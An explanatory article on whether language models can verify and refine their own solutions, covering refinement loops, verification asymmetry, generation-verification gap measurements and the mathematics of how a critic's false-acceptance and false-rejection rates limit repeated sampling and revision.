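# Can a Language Model Find the Flaws in Its Own Solutions? Self-Verification and Sequential Refinement

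## What it means for a model to refine its own solution

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a mathematics problem or a programming task, it produces a solution, but its first solution to a hard problem is often wrong. One remedy is sequential refinement, in which a critic examines the draft, the model writes a new version in response to the criticism, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the user's budget allows. When the model critiques its own draft, the method depends on self-verification, the model's ability to judge its own work.

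Refinement is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each problem after training has ended. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anything the model gains from a round of criticism exists only in the text it is working from and is lost when the session ends.

### Parallel sampling and sequential refinement

A model can also use extra computation to attempt the problem many times from scratch. This is called parallel sampling, and a rule then picks one of the results. A common rule is self-consistency, which returns the most frequent final answer. It does not need a critic, but a program must be able to compare the answers, so it works better for problems with numerical answers than for proofs.

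Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, describe both forms with three rules, one for starting, one for moving from one state to the next, and one for choosing the output. Self-consistency starts with many independent answers, leaves them unchanged, and outputs the majority answer. A refinement method starts with one answer, criticises and revises it, and outputs the latest version. Some methods combine the two. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists a further regime, internal scaling, in which the model itself adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

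Sequential refinement might reach solutions that sampling cannot. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a hundred fresh attempts will almost certainly fail, but a model that builds on a partly correct draft may arrive at an idea it would rarely produce from scratch. Depending on earlier drafts can also trap the model. Rance and colleagues call a set of answers an attractor if the process is unlikely to leave once it enters. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within the first four states. Some attractors contain the right answer, and staying in those is desirable. But among pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors, 15.4% had one run whose attractor held only wrong answers while the other's included a correct one, so at least some of the trapped runs missed a solution the model could find.

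Researchers usually score these methods by pass@1, the average share of single attempts that are correct. For a refinement loop, the attempt is the solution the loop returns. In 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* treated revision and sampling as complementary, with the best mix depending on the question's difficulty. Using a model specially trained to revise, it matched or beat plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation.

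Ordinary models without that training have gained less. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave low-cost models up to four times the output allowance of a single attempt on 60 competition mathematics problems. Sampling three solutions and letting the same model choose among them raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points across five models. Only two of the models had room to run a single round of critique and revision, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Sampling raised accuracy on those same two models by about 4.2 points on average, so the smaller number of models does not explain the gap. With sampling, one of the two rose from 46 correct answers to 52, while the other fell from 31 to 30. Revision cost roughly half as much as sampling, or less.

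### The loop, step by step

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) write the loop in compact notation in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. Let $x$ be the problem, $G$ the generator that writes solutions, and $V$ the critic. The symbol $\sim$ means "sampled from", since the same prompt can yield different text each time.

1. **Draft.** The generator writes a first solution, $y_0 \sim G(\cdot \mid x)$.
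2. **Verdict and feedback.** In round $r$ the critic reads the problem and the latest solution and returns two things, $(v_r, f_r) \sim V(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1})$. The verdict $v_r$ is either "accept" or "reject". The feedback $f_r$ is what the critic has to say beyond that.
3. **Revision.** After a rejection, the generator writes $y_r \sim G(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1}, f_r)$, with the old solution and the feedback both in view.
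4. **Stopping.** The loop ends at the first acceptance, or after $R$ rounds.

The critic's verdict determines whether the loop continues, and its feedback influences the next revision. If the critic accepts a wrong solution (a false acceptance), the loop ends with the error still in place, while a false rejection sends a correct solution back for unnecessary changes.

Refinement loops differ in when they stop and in what they show the generator. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions loops that stop when the quality of the output levels off. In *SETS*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) show the generator every earlier attempt with its feedback, while Wu and Raghunathan show it only the last. SETS also runs many refinement loops in parallel and takes a majority vote over the results. It uses a crude rule to decide whether a critique accepts or rejects a solution.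 A reply that contains a phrase such as "solution is incorrect" counts as a rejection, and any other reply counts as an acceptance, so a rambling critique that never gives a verdict would end the loop. If the rounds run out, SETS returns the last revision without checking it.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, repairing

A model asked to "find all real $x$ with $x^2 = 9$" might take the square root of both sides and answer "$x = 3$" in its draft. A critic substitutes 3 into the equation, gets $9 = 9$, and accepts the draft. The critic's arithmetic is right, but it should have rejected the draft because the problem asked for every solution and $x = -3$ also works. Substituting 3 can't show whether there are other solutions.

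A better critic could help in several ways, all of which are called "self-correction". It could notice that the answer is incomplete, perhaps only because quadratic equations often have two roots. It could locate the error in the square-root step. It could explain that 3 and −3 have the same square, so the step discarded a possibility. Or it could repair the solution by writing "$x = 3$ or $x = -3$". None of these guarantees the next. A model can even repair the solution without noticing anything wrong, by solving the problem again and happening to get both roots.

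That last case seems to occur in practice. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested the abilities separately, using wrong answers that older models had given to school-level word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The detection figures need care because every solution in the test was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

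Telling a model where its error is helps if the location is right. In an experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that was told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors. With hints from a detector that flags suspect stretches of text, it corrected 19.9%. Li's hints came from the models' own attempts to find the faulty step, and with them GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. A third model, DeepSeek-Chat, went from 5 corrections to 8, out of only 30 errors. Wrong hints may have led the models to focus on correct steps, though Li did not check the hints against human annotations.

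In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) centre their method on locating the error. The model writes its reasoning in discrete steps. If the solution is wrong, the model names the first faulty step, and the system discards everything from that step on and has the model continue from the last good one. They point out that the hard part is finding the faulty step. Once it has been identified exactly, repair is not difficult, because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the ability that produced the draft.

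Explaining what is wrong with a solution can also help more than just reporting that it is wrong. Wu and Raghunathan replaced the critic's verdicts with perfectly accurate ones and varied only the feedback. The generator was a small model, Qwen3-8B. On problems it solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, its own written criticism, even without critique training, raised final pass@1 by 5.2 points over a bare notice that the solution appeared to be incorrect.

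Earlier work also distinguished noticing a flaw from explaining it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on three separate tasks: judging whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique of it, and rewriting it in response to a critique. Most of their tests used summaries of short texts. They found no clear trend that, as models grew, their ability to write critiques caught up with their ability to judge whether an answer had flaws. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in their critiques.

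### Where the criticism comes from

Nothing in the notation says what $V$ is, and much of the disagreement over self-correction comes from people filling that slot differently.

The simplest critic is the same model in the same conversation, where it still sees the draft and reasoning as its own earlier words. The next simplest is the same model in a fresh conversation, where it sees the problem and a solution but not who wrote it. Researchers can introduce this difference into an experiment without noticing. Li's detection prompt referred to "this solution", while the correction prompt told the model to verify "your previous solution", so the two measurements differ in framing as well as in task.

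Another model can also serve as critic, and it may or may not miss the same errors as the model that wrote the solution. A program can do the job too, such as a set of software tests or Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A program is reliable only about the property it checks. One that substitutes candidate values into $x^2 = 9$ will always accept "$x = 3$", while one that computes the full set of roots will reject it because a root is missing. Finally, an experimenter can compare the answer with an answer key, here the set $\{-3, 3\}$. Papers often call this an oracle. It can't help someone who doesn't already know the answer, but it is useful for isolating one ability. Samanta and colleagues, for example, use it to find out how well models locate errors in solutions already known to be wrong.

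*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for the most demanding case, in which a model revises its solution using only its own judgement, with no answer key, tool or other model. Only the first two critics above fit this definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks sources of judgement from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and reports that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked sources.

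### Self-Refine and Reflexion

The same survey credits two methods from 2023 with establishing the loop of generating, criticising and revising. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a single model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, with no further training. They reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over single drafts from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the tasks involved improving a text, for instance by making it more positive, and improvement is a looser standard than correctness.

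*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection step that turns the score into written advice. A small memory, usually one to three pieces of advice, carries over to the next attempt. The headline result was 91% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, another Python benchmark, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4 alone at 80.1%.

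The evaluator accounts for much of that difference. For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests, small checks that run the code on sample inputs, and the loop stopped when the code passed them. Of the programs that passed, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, and the loop stopped before the model could fix them. For question answering, the evaluator compared the model's answer with the correct one. Huang and colleagues later traced some of the early gains in this line of work to this use of correct answers.

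Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of the loop separately, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With written reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no reflection, it again solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Eight points is only four problems here, so the exact differences mean little, but the pattern is consistent with the role of each part. The tests showed whether a program was right, which the model could not reliably judge itself, and reflection helped the model use a failed test to repair the program.

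Both methods assume that a model can notice things when reading a solution that it missed when writing it. Huang and colleagues found this assumption paradoxical because the model uses the same weights and knowledge for both tasks. If it can detect a flaw, it is unclear why it made the flaw in the first place.

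## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

A common answer to Huang and colleagues' puzzle is that checking a solution takes less work than finding one, so a model can fail at the harder task and still manage the easier one. Written out in steps, the argument for self-refinement is:

1. For many problems, checking a proposed solution costs less than producing one.
2. A language model inherits this advantage, so it judges solutions more reliably than it writes them.
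3. A model can therefore improve its own answers by checking them and acting on what it finds.

Researchers often call the first point "verification asymmetry". *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites it as a reason to doubt that a critic must always be one of the strongest models available.

### Problems that are hard to solve and quick to check

Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. The task is to colour the points of a network with, say, three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. A network of 50 points has $3^{50}$ possible colourings, about $7 \times 10^{23}$, and every known method becomes impractically slow on some large networks. To check a finished colouring, you only have to go through the links one by one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large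 Language Models*, used networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. With 50 points, such a network has at most 144 links, and their checking program is a single loop.

Complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, places such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. For the question "are three colours enough?", a valid colouring is the certificate. NP also includes easy problems. Its hardest problems, such as graph colouring, are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most researchers believe that the answer is no, but nobody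 has proved it.

*RLVE* (2025), which builds practice problems for training language models, uses the fact that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. To create a Sudoku puzzle, a program fills in a complete grid at random and blanks out some cells. It then checks a model's answer against the rules of Sudoku, and never has to solve a puzzle itself.

### Where checking is no longer cheap

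A valid three-colouring proves that three colours are enough, but no comparably short proof is known for the claim that three colours are *not* enough. A critic would have to rule out every possible three-colouring. Claims of completeness, such as "these are all the solutions", often have the same problem, which is why substituting 3 into $x^2 = 9$ could not show that the answer was complete. Stechly and colleagues avoided this by computing the minimum number of colours needed in advance and including it in the problem, so the critic only had to look for clashes.

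Factual questions are difficult for another reason. Someone who doesn't know the capital of a country can't work it out from the question, and a proposed answer has no steps to inspect. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) draws an informal analogy between NP problems and tasks that can be checked once the right supporting information is available. It distinguishes these tasks from those that have no efficient verifier.

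Checking is less obviously easier than finding when the solution is a long argument in ordinary language. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares reasoning to a map whose places are intermediate conclusions and whose roads are valid inferences. Writing a proof means finding a route from the assumptions to the conclusion, while checking it only means confirming that each road on the given route exists. The comparison holds if a reader can judge each inference quickly and on its own. But a sentence in a real proof may skip a case or apply a theorem where its conditions fail, and the reader has to reconstruct the missing reasoning to notice.

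In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade every step of 200 solutions written by leading models, mostly proofs for recent olympiad-level problems. The grading took over 500 hours including repeat reviews, or more than two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models, took up to 15 minutes to write one. People and models work at such different speeds that these times don't show which task is harder, but the checking was slow. Models can also miss gaps in a proof when they check it. In one solution, Gemini showed that a claim held for a single input and then asserted it in general, and a fairly strong open model accepted the step.

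### Does a language model inherit the advantage?

A check that takes a program little computation may still be hard for a language model. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that models find checking easier than solving, on the grounds that most people believe P and NP differ and that language models are aligned with most people. But a model's agreement that P and NP differ is not evidence that it checks solutions well. Complexity theory also describes how the computation needed by the best possible program grows with problem size, so it implies little about how one particular model handles one small puzzle.

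Stechly and colleagues argue that computational complexity should be irrelevant to a language model to the extent that it performs "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles its training data. Such a model would do well on familiar material, however hard the underlying computation. Asked whether a graph colouring is valid, it would give a typical reply to such a question without checking that linked nodes have different colours. In their experiments, checking its own work lowered GPT-4's score in three of four domains.

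The objection is weaker for models that reason in many written steps. If a model lists each link and compares the colours at its two ends, it is doing the check, even if it produces each line by something like retrieval. A check that takes 144 short steps gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake than a search through millions of colourings, so complexity does matter for these models.

Pandit and colleagues' results fit this reply. They scored critics from 0 to 100 with a measure that is high only if a critic both accepts correct steps and rejects wrong ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. The smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9, whereas a majority vote over as many as 16 of its quick judgements barely helped. If the models were only looking up verdicts, longer reasoning should have made little difference.

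The same researchers also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so on those problems the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. The comparison favors checking, though, because on a solution with no correct steps, a critic that guessed at random would still judge about half of them correctly.

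The ability to check solutions is also related to the ability to find them. The weaker critics in this study marked nearly every step correct, and models that were better at mathematics were generally better critics. Yet *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems better does not equally improve its ability to check its own answers. A model may also be more lenient with its own work than another checker would be. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) changed only the checker, keeping the candidate solutions, the prompt and the decision rule fixed. The model that had written the solutions judged them sound roughly ten times as often as an independent checker did, and this leniency made self-checking do more harm than good.

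### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, set out to measure how much a model's judgement is worth in practice. Let $f$ be the generator, and let $u(x, y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a correct answer to problem $x$ and 0 if it isn't. The generator's accuracy is

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[u(x, y)].$$

A critic $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g(x, y)$, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution,

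$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x, y)),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

When the critic passes or fails each answer, this is the accuracy of the answers it passes minus the accuracy of all the answers. In self-checking, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Their example is a word problem about a babysitter who earns \$12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of five sampled answers give the correct \$10, so accuracy is 60%. The critic keeps two of the correct answers and one wrong answer of \$8, and discards the rest. Accuracy among the remaining three answers is 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points, despite one false acceptance and one false rejection.

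A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, or about 17%. Both quantities measure how well a model selects among finished answers, as in parallel sampling, but not whether it could repair the answers it rejects.

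### How the gap changed with scale

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released in 2023 and 2024. Base models have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. The researchers tried several kinds of check, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score with written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers.

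On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every kind of check, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. With some kinds of check, including reasoned scores, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

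Pairing models of different sizes separated the critic's effect from the generator's. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smallest Qwen-2 model's accuracy rose by 21.6 points when the largest, with 72 billion weights, checked its answers. The largest model gained 2.3 points from checking its own answers and lost 3.1 points when the smallest model checked them. Stronger critics helped more, and stronger generators made errors that were harder to catch.

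The gap almost vanished on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial one. These are the figures for Qwen-2, in percentages and percentage points:

| Weights (billions) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
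| 72 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The Sudoku results fit poorly with the claim that models benefit from checking being easier than solving. Sudoku's rules are simple and a grid is quick to check, yet most of the models gained nothing from checking. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suggested that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen many examples of checked mathematics in training but few of checked Sudoku. For the 72-billion-weight model, however, selection nearly tripled accuracy, a much larger improvement than on mathematics.

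They also retrained models on the answers that passed the models' own checks and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. The retrained models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, possibly because they could not recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

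Song and colleagues expected the trivia result, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so checking should add little. But later, in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce them. At some stages, the models judged well above chance while almost never recalling the fact. With enough training, most of them became good at both.

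Something similar happens with real facts. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates also held for its own answers, about 87% of the answers it accepted would be right.

They may not hold, however, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it already finds likely. Davidson and colleagues also use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between judging and answering, but they did not test whether models could use it to choose among their own answers. So their findings show that a model can recognize an answer before it can recall it, but they don't contradict the near-zero gain that Song and colleagues measured.

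More reasoning did not meaningfully improve either ability in the newer models, in contrast to the results on mathematical proofs. That makes sense if there is nothing to work out, and it suggests that "approximate retrieval" describes factual questions better than multi-step checks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, suggesting that a model may detect that its reasoning is fragile but not that a fluent answer is false.

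### What reliable verification is worth

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that information about correctness becomes more valuable as budgets grow. They use "verification" to mean labels that mark solutions as right or wrong, or a critic trained on such labels, but not a model's untrained opinion of its own work. Their proof does not assume that checking is easier than solving.

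They compare two ways of training a model to use a budget of $H$ tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A verifier-free method imitates $n$ correct solutions written by an expert. A verifier-based method learns from labels on $n$ solutions sampled from the model itself, without seeing any expert solutions. The reward is 0 for each token until the solution reaches the right answer and 1 for each token after that, so a faster solution earns more.

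Under their assumptions, any verifier-free method falls short of the expert by an amount that grows like $H/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. A simple verifier-based method falls short of the best comparable expert by at most about $H/n$. If the training data $n$ grows in proportion to the budget $H$, the gap between these shortfalls grows like $\sqrt{H}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are 100 and 1 when $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, and 200 and 1 when both are 40,000.

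The result depends on two properties of the model before this training. First, its solutions must be heterogeneous, meaning they vary widely in how many tokens they need to reach the answer. Imitation then works poorly because the examples differ so much and nothing marks the efficient ones. Second, its rewards must be "anti-concentrated", meaning that on every problem the model has at least some fixed chance of beating its own average reward by a set margin. Without that chance, there would be no better solutions for the labels to pick out. The result also requires that the expert not differ too much from the original model.

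In one experiment, they trained Llama models on sequences of wrong attempts followed by a correct one, so that the models learned to revise their solutions repeatedly without a critic. Sampling many solutions and choosing one with a trained critic achieved similar accuracy on competition mathematics with about an eighth of the tokens. Revision did better on problems where the model's solutions varied little, partly because the trained critic made mistakes. This work supports verification with labels or trained critics, but it doesn't directly support asking an ordinary model whether its answer is right.

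### Comparing two solutions instead of scoring one

The way a model is asked to judge also matters. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. On one programming problem, a model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only four were correct, and the program it selected was too slow to pass. When it compared solutions in pairs, it chose a correct one that used a faster algorithm. Singh and colleagues argue that scores given in isolation don't share a common scale, while a comparison only requires the model to decide which of two solutions is better.

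Their method runs a tournament in which the model reads two solutions together and rates each from 1 to 10. A solution's standing is its win rate, with each result weighted by the difference between the two ratings. If a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the win has six times the weight of the loss, so the solution's standing is 6/7 instead of 1/2. After every solution has had a minimum number of comparisons, the tournament concentrates on pairs with similar standings, where another result is most informative.

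Models chose correct solutions more often when they compared candidates in pairs than when they scored each one separately. When gpt-oss-20B selected among 16 solutions to competitive programming problems, it reached 73.3% with pairwise comparison and 66.1% with separate scores. On one set of competition mathematics problems, pairwise comparison was ahead by 10 points. Comparisons take extra calls to the model, but they also did better when both methods had the same total budget. With 64 calls per problem, a small Qwen3 model averaged 45% on programming benchmarks with comparisons and about 33% with separate scores. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 real software bugs and chose among them without running any code. Taking the first fix resolved 26.3% of the bugs, separate scoring 28.3%, and pairwise comparison 33.3%.

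Pairwise comparison is easier to use for choosing among parallel samples than for running a refinement loop. In a loop, a model could compare each revision with the previous draft and keep the better one, which might prevent some harmful edits. But comparison doesn't tell the model when to stop, because both drafts may be wrong. In tournaments between samples, Song and colleagues found that each extra round generally helped less, because the surviving wrong answers are increasingly the ones the critic mistakenly prefers.

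## How a critic's error rates limit refinement

How much a refinement loop can improve answers depends on how often its critic accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. This relationship can be calculated exactly for two simplified loops. In RESTART, the solver discards each rejected answer and writes a new one. In REVISE, it edits its current answer each round. Most real loops fall between the two.

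### Restarting until the critic accepts

Suppose that a fresh answer is correct with probability $p$, and that the critic accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. The rate of false acceptance is then $f$, and the rate of false rejection is $1-t$. A draw is correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. RESTART returns the first answer the critic accepts, so the probability that this answer is correct is

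$$A = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

If a model answers correctly with probability $p=0.2$, and its critic accepts correct answers at rate $t=0.8$ and wrong ones at rate $f=0.1$, then in 100 draws the critic accepts an average of 16 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so 67% of accepted answers are correct. Cutting $f$ to 0.01 reduces the wrong acceptances to 0.8 and raises the correct share to 95%. On a harder problem with $p=0.02$, the original critic accepts 1.6 correct answers and 9.8 wrong ones per 100 draws, so only 14% of accepted answers are correct.

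The critic multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $t/f$, which is 8 here. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 into only 8 to 49. So a critic that is good enough for moderately hard problems can still leave an answer probably wrong on problems the solver rarely gets right.

More rounds make it more likely that the critic accepts an answer, but they don't change $A$, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The critic accepts a draw with probability $s = pt + (1-p)f$, so the loop needs $1/s$ draws on average, about four in the first example. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that with at most $N$ draws, the chance of returning a correct answer is $A\,(1-(1-s)^N)$. In the first example, this is 16% for one draw and 62% for ten, and it levels off at 67%. The chance of returning a wrong answer also rises, from 8% for one draw to 31% for ten, and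 levels off at 33%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) considered models that use unit tests to check their programs. They concluded that if a strong model's single attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model can't catch up, however many programs it samples.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, checked the formula against real resampling. They computed $A-p$, the generation-verification gap under another name, for all 144 solver-critic pairings of 12 models. It predicted the actual gain from drawing up to ten answers. The prediction was better at ten draws than at three, as expected, since the formula describes the limit of many draws.

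False rejections do less damage in RESTART. A sound verifier has $f=0$, so everything it accepts is correct, and rejecting some correct answers only means more draws are needed. False rejections matter more when draws are scarce. In one of Iyengar's tests, on fixes for real software bugs, a single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Discarding the fixes that a language-model critic scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the critic rejected good fixes and there was no second attempt.

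The rate $f$ also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the critic and a longer set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Both results fit the formula, because a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to catch but much rarer. If $t=1$, a solver that is right 10% of the time with $f=0.015$ has $A=88\%$, while one that is right 90% of the time with $f=0.31$ has $A=97\%$.

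On a mixed set of problems, answers accepted late are less likely to be correct than answers accepted early. Suppose half the problems have $p=0.2$ and half have $p=0.02$, with $t=0.8$ and $f=0.1$ for both. About 50% of the answers accepted on the first draw are correct. By the eleventh draw, the loop has already accepted an answer to most of the easier problems, and only 30% of new acceptances are correct. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong one loses half a point, the expected score rises through the ninth draw and falls from the tenth. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern on HumanEval. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts, and for weak models it could be zero.

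### Making the critic stricter

When a critic gives scores, raising the acceptance threshold lowers $f$ but also lowers $t$. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off in *ROC-n-reroll* using the critic's ROC curve, which plots $t$ against $f$ for every threshold. At each point on the curve, their formula for accuracy is the same as the RESTART formula.

Accuracy depends on the ratio $t/f$, so a stricter threshold helps only if $f$ falls proportionally faster than $t$. As the threshold rises towards the point where nothing passes, both rates usually shrink to zero, and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at its origin. If that slope is $k$, accuracy tends to

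$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}.$$

With $k=8$ and $p=0.2$, this limit is again 67%, no matter how many answers the user draws. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some threshold accepts correct answers and no wrong ones. Drawing a fixed number of answers and returning the highest-scoring one leads to the same limit.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that results at small budgets don't reveal this limit. Accuracy at small budgets depends on the end of the curve where the critic accepts almost everything, while accuracy at large budgets depends on the end where it accepts almost nothing. The theory covers one problem at a time, but the same pattern appeared across the whole GSM8K benchmark of word problems. With a small Qwen3 model writing the answers, critics with 4 and 32 billion weights gave the same accuracy at small budgets but clearly different accuracy at larger ones.

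### Revising the same answer

In REVISE, each round turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $u$ and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $d$. If $a_n$ is the accuracy after $n$ rounds, then

$$a_{n+1} = (1-d)\,a_n + u\,(1-a_n).$$

Accuracy stops changing when $a_{n+1}=a_n$, which happens at $a^* = u/(u+d)$. Solving for later rounds gives

$$a_n = a^* + (1-u-d)^n\,(a_0 - a^*).$$

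Accuracy approaches the same limit whatever the starting accuracy $a_0$. With $u=0.2$ and $d=0.05$, the limit is 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance. A solver that starts at 50% rises to 57.5% after one round and 63.1% after two, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 85.6%.

A round of refinement helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. This requires $u/d > a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the solver's accuracy before the round, $u$ is the fraction of wrong answers repaired, and $d$ is the fraction of correct answers spoiled. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this threshold rises quickly with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, $u$ must be more than three times $d$, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times $d$. At 95%, a procedure that spoils more than one in 19 correct answers would therefore lower accuracy even if it repaired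 every wrong answer.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for one round of revision in 29 open models. The last column of the table below shows where REVISE would end if the rates stayed the same in later rounds. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | After one round | $u$ | $d$ | Implied limit |
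|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 43% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 86% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 88% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones but still gained 25 points, because it had few correct answers to lose. The larger model lost a point even though it changed only 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

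The REVISE equation above for accuracy after one revision already appeared in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which splits self-correction into a "confidence level", $1-d$, and a "critique score", $u$. The equation holds for any set of before-and-after results because it is only a tally of them.

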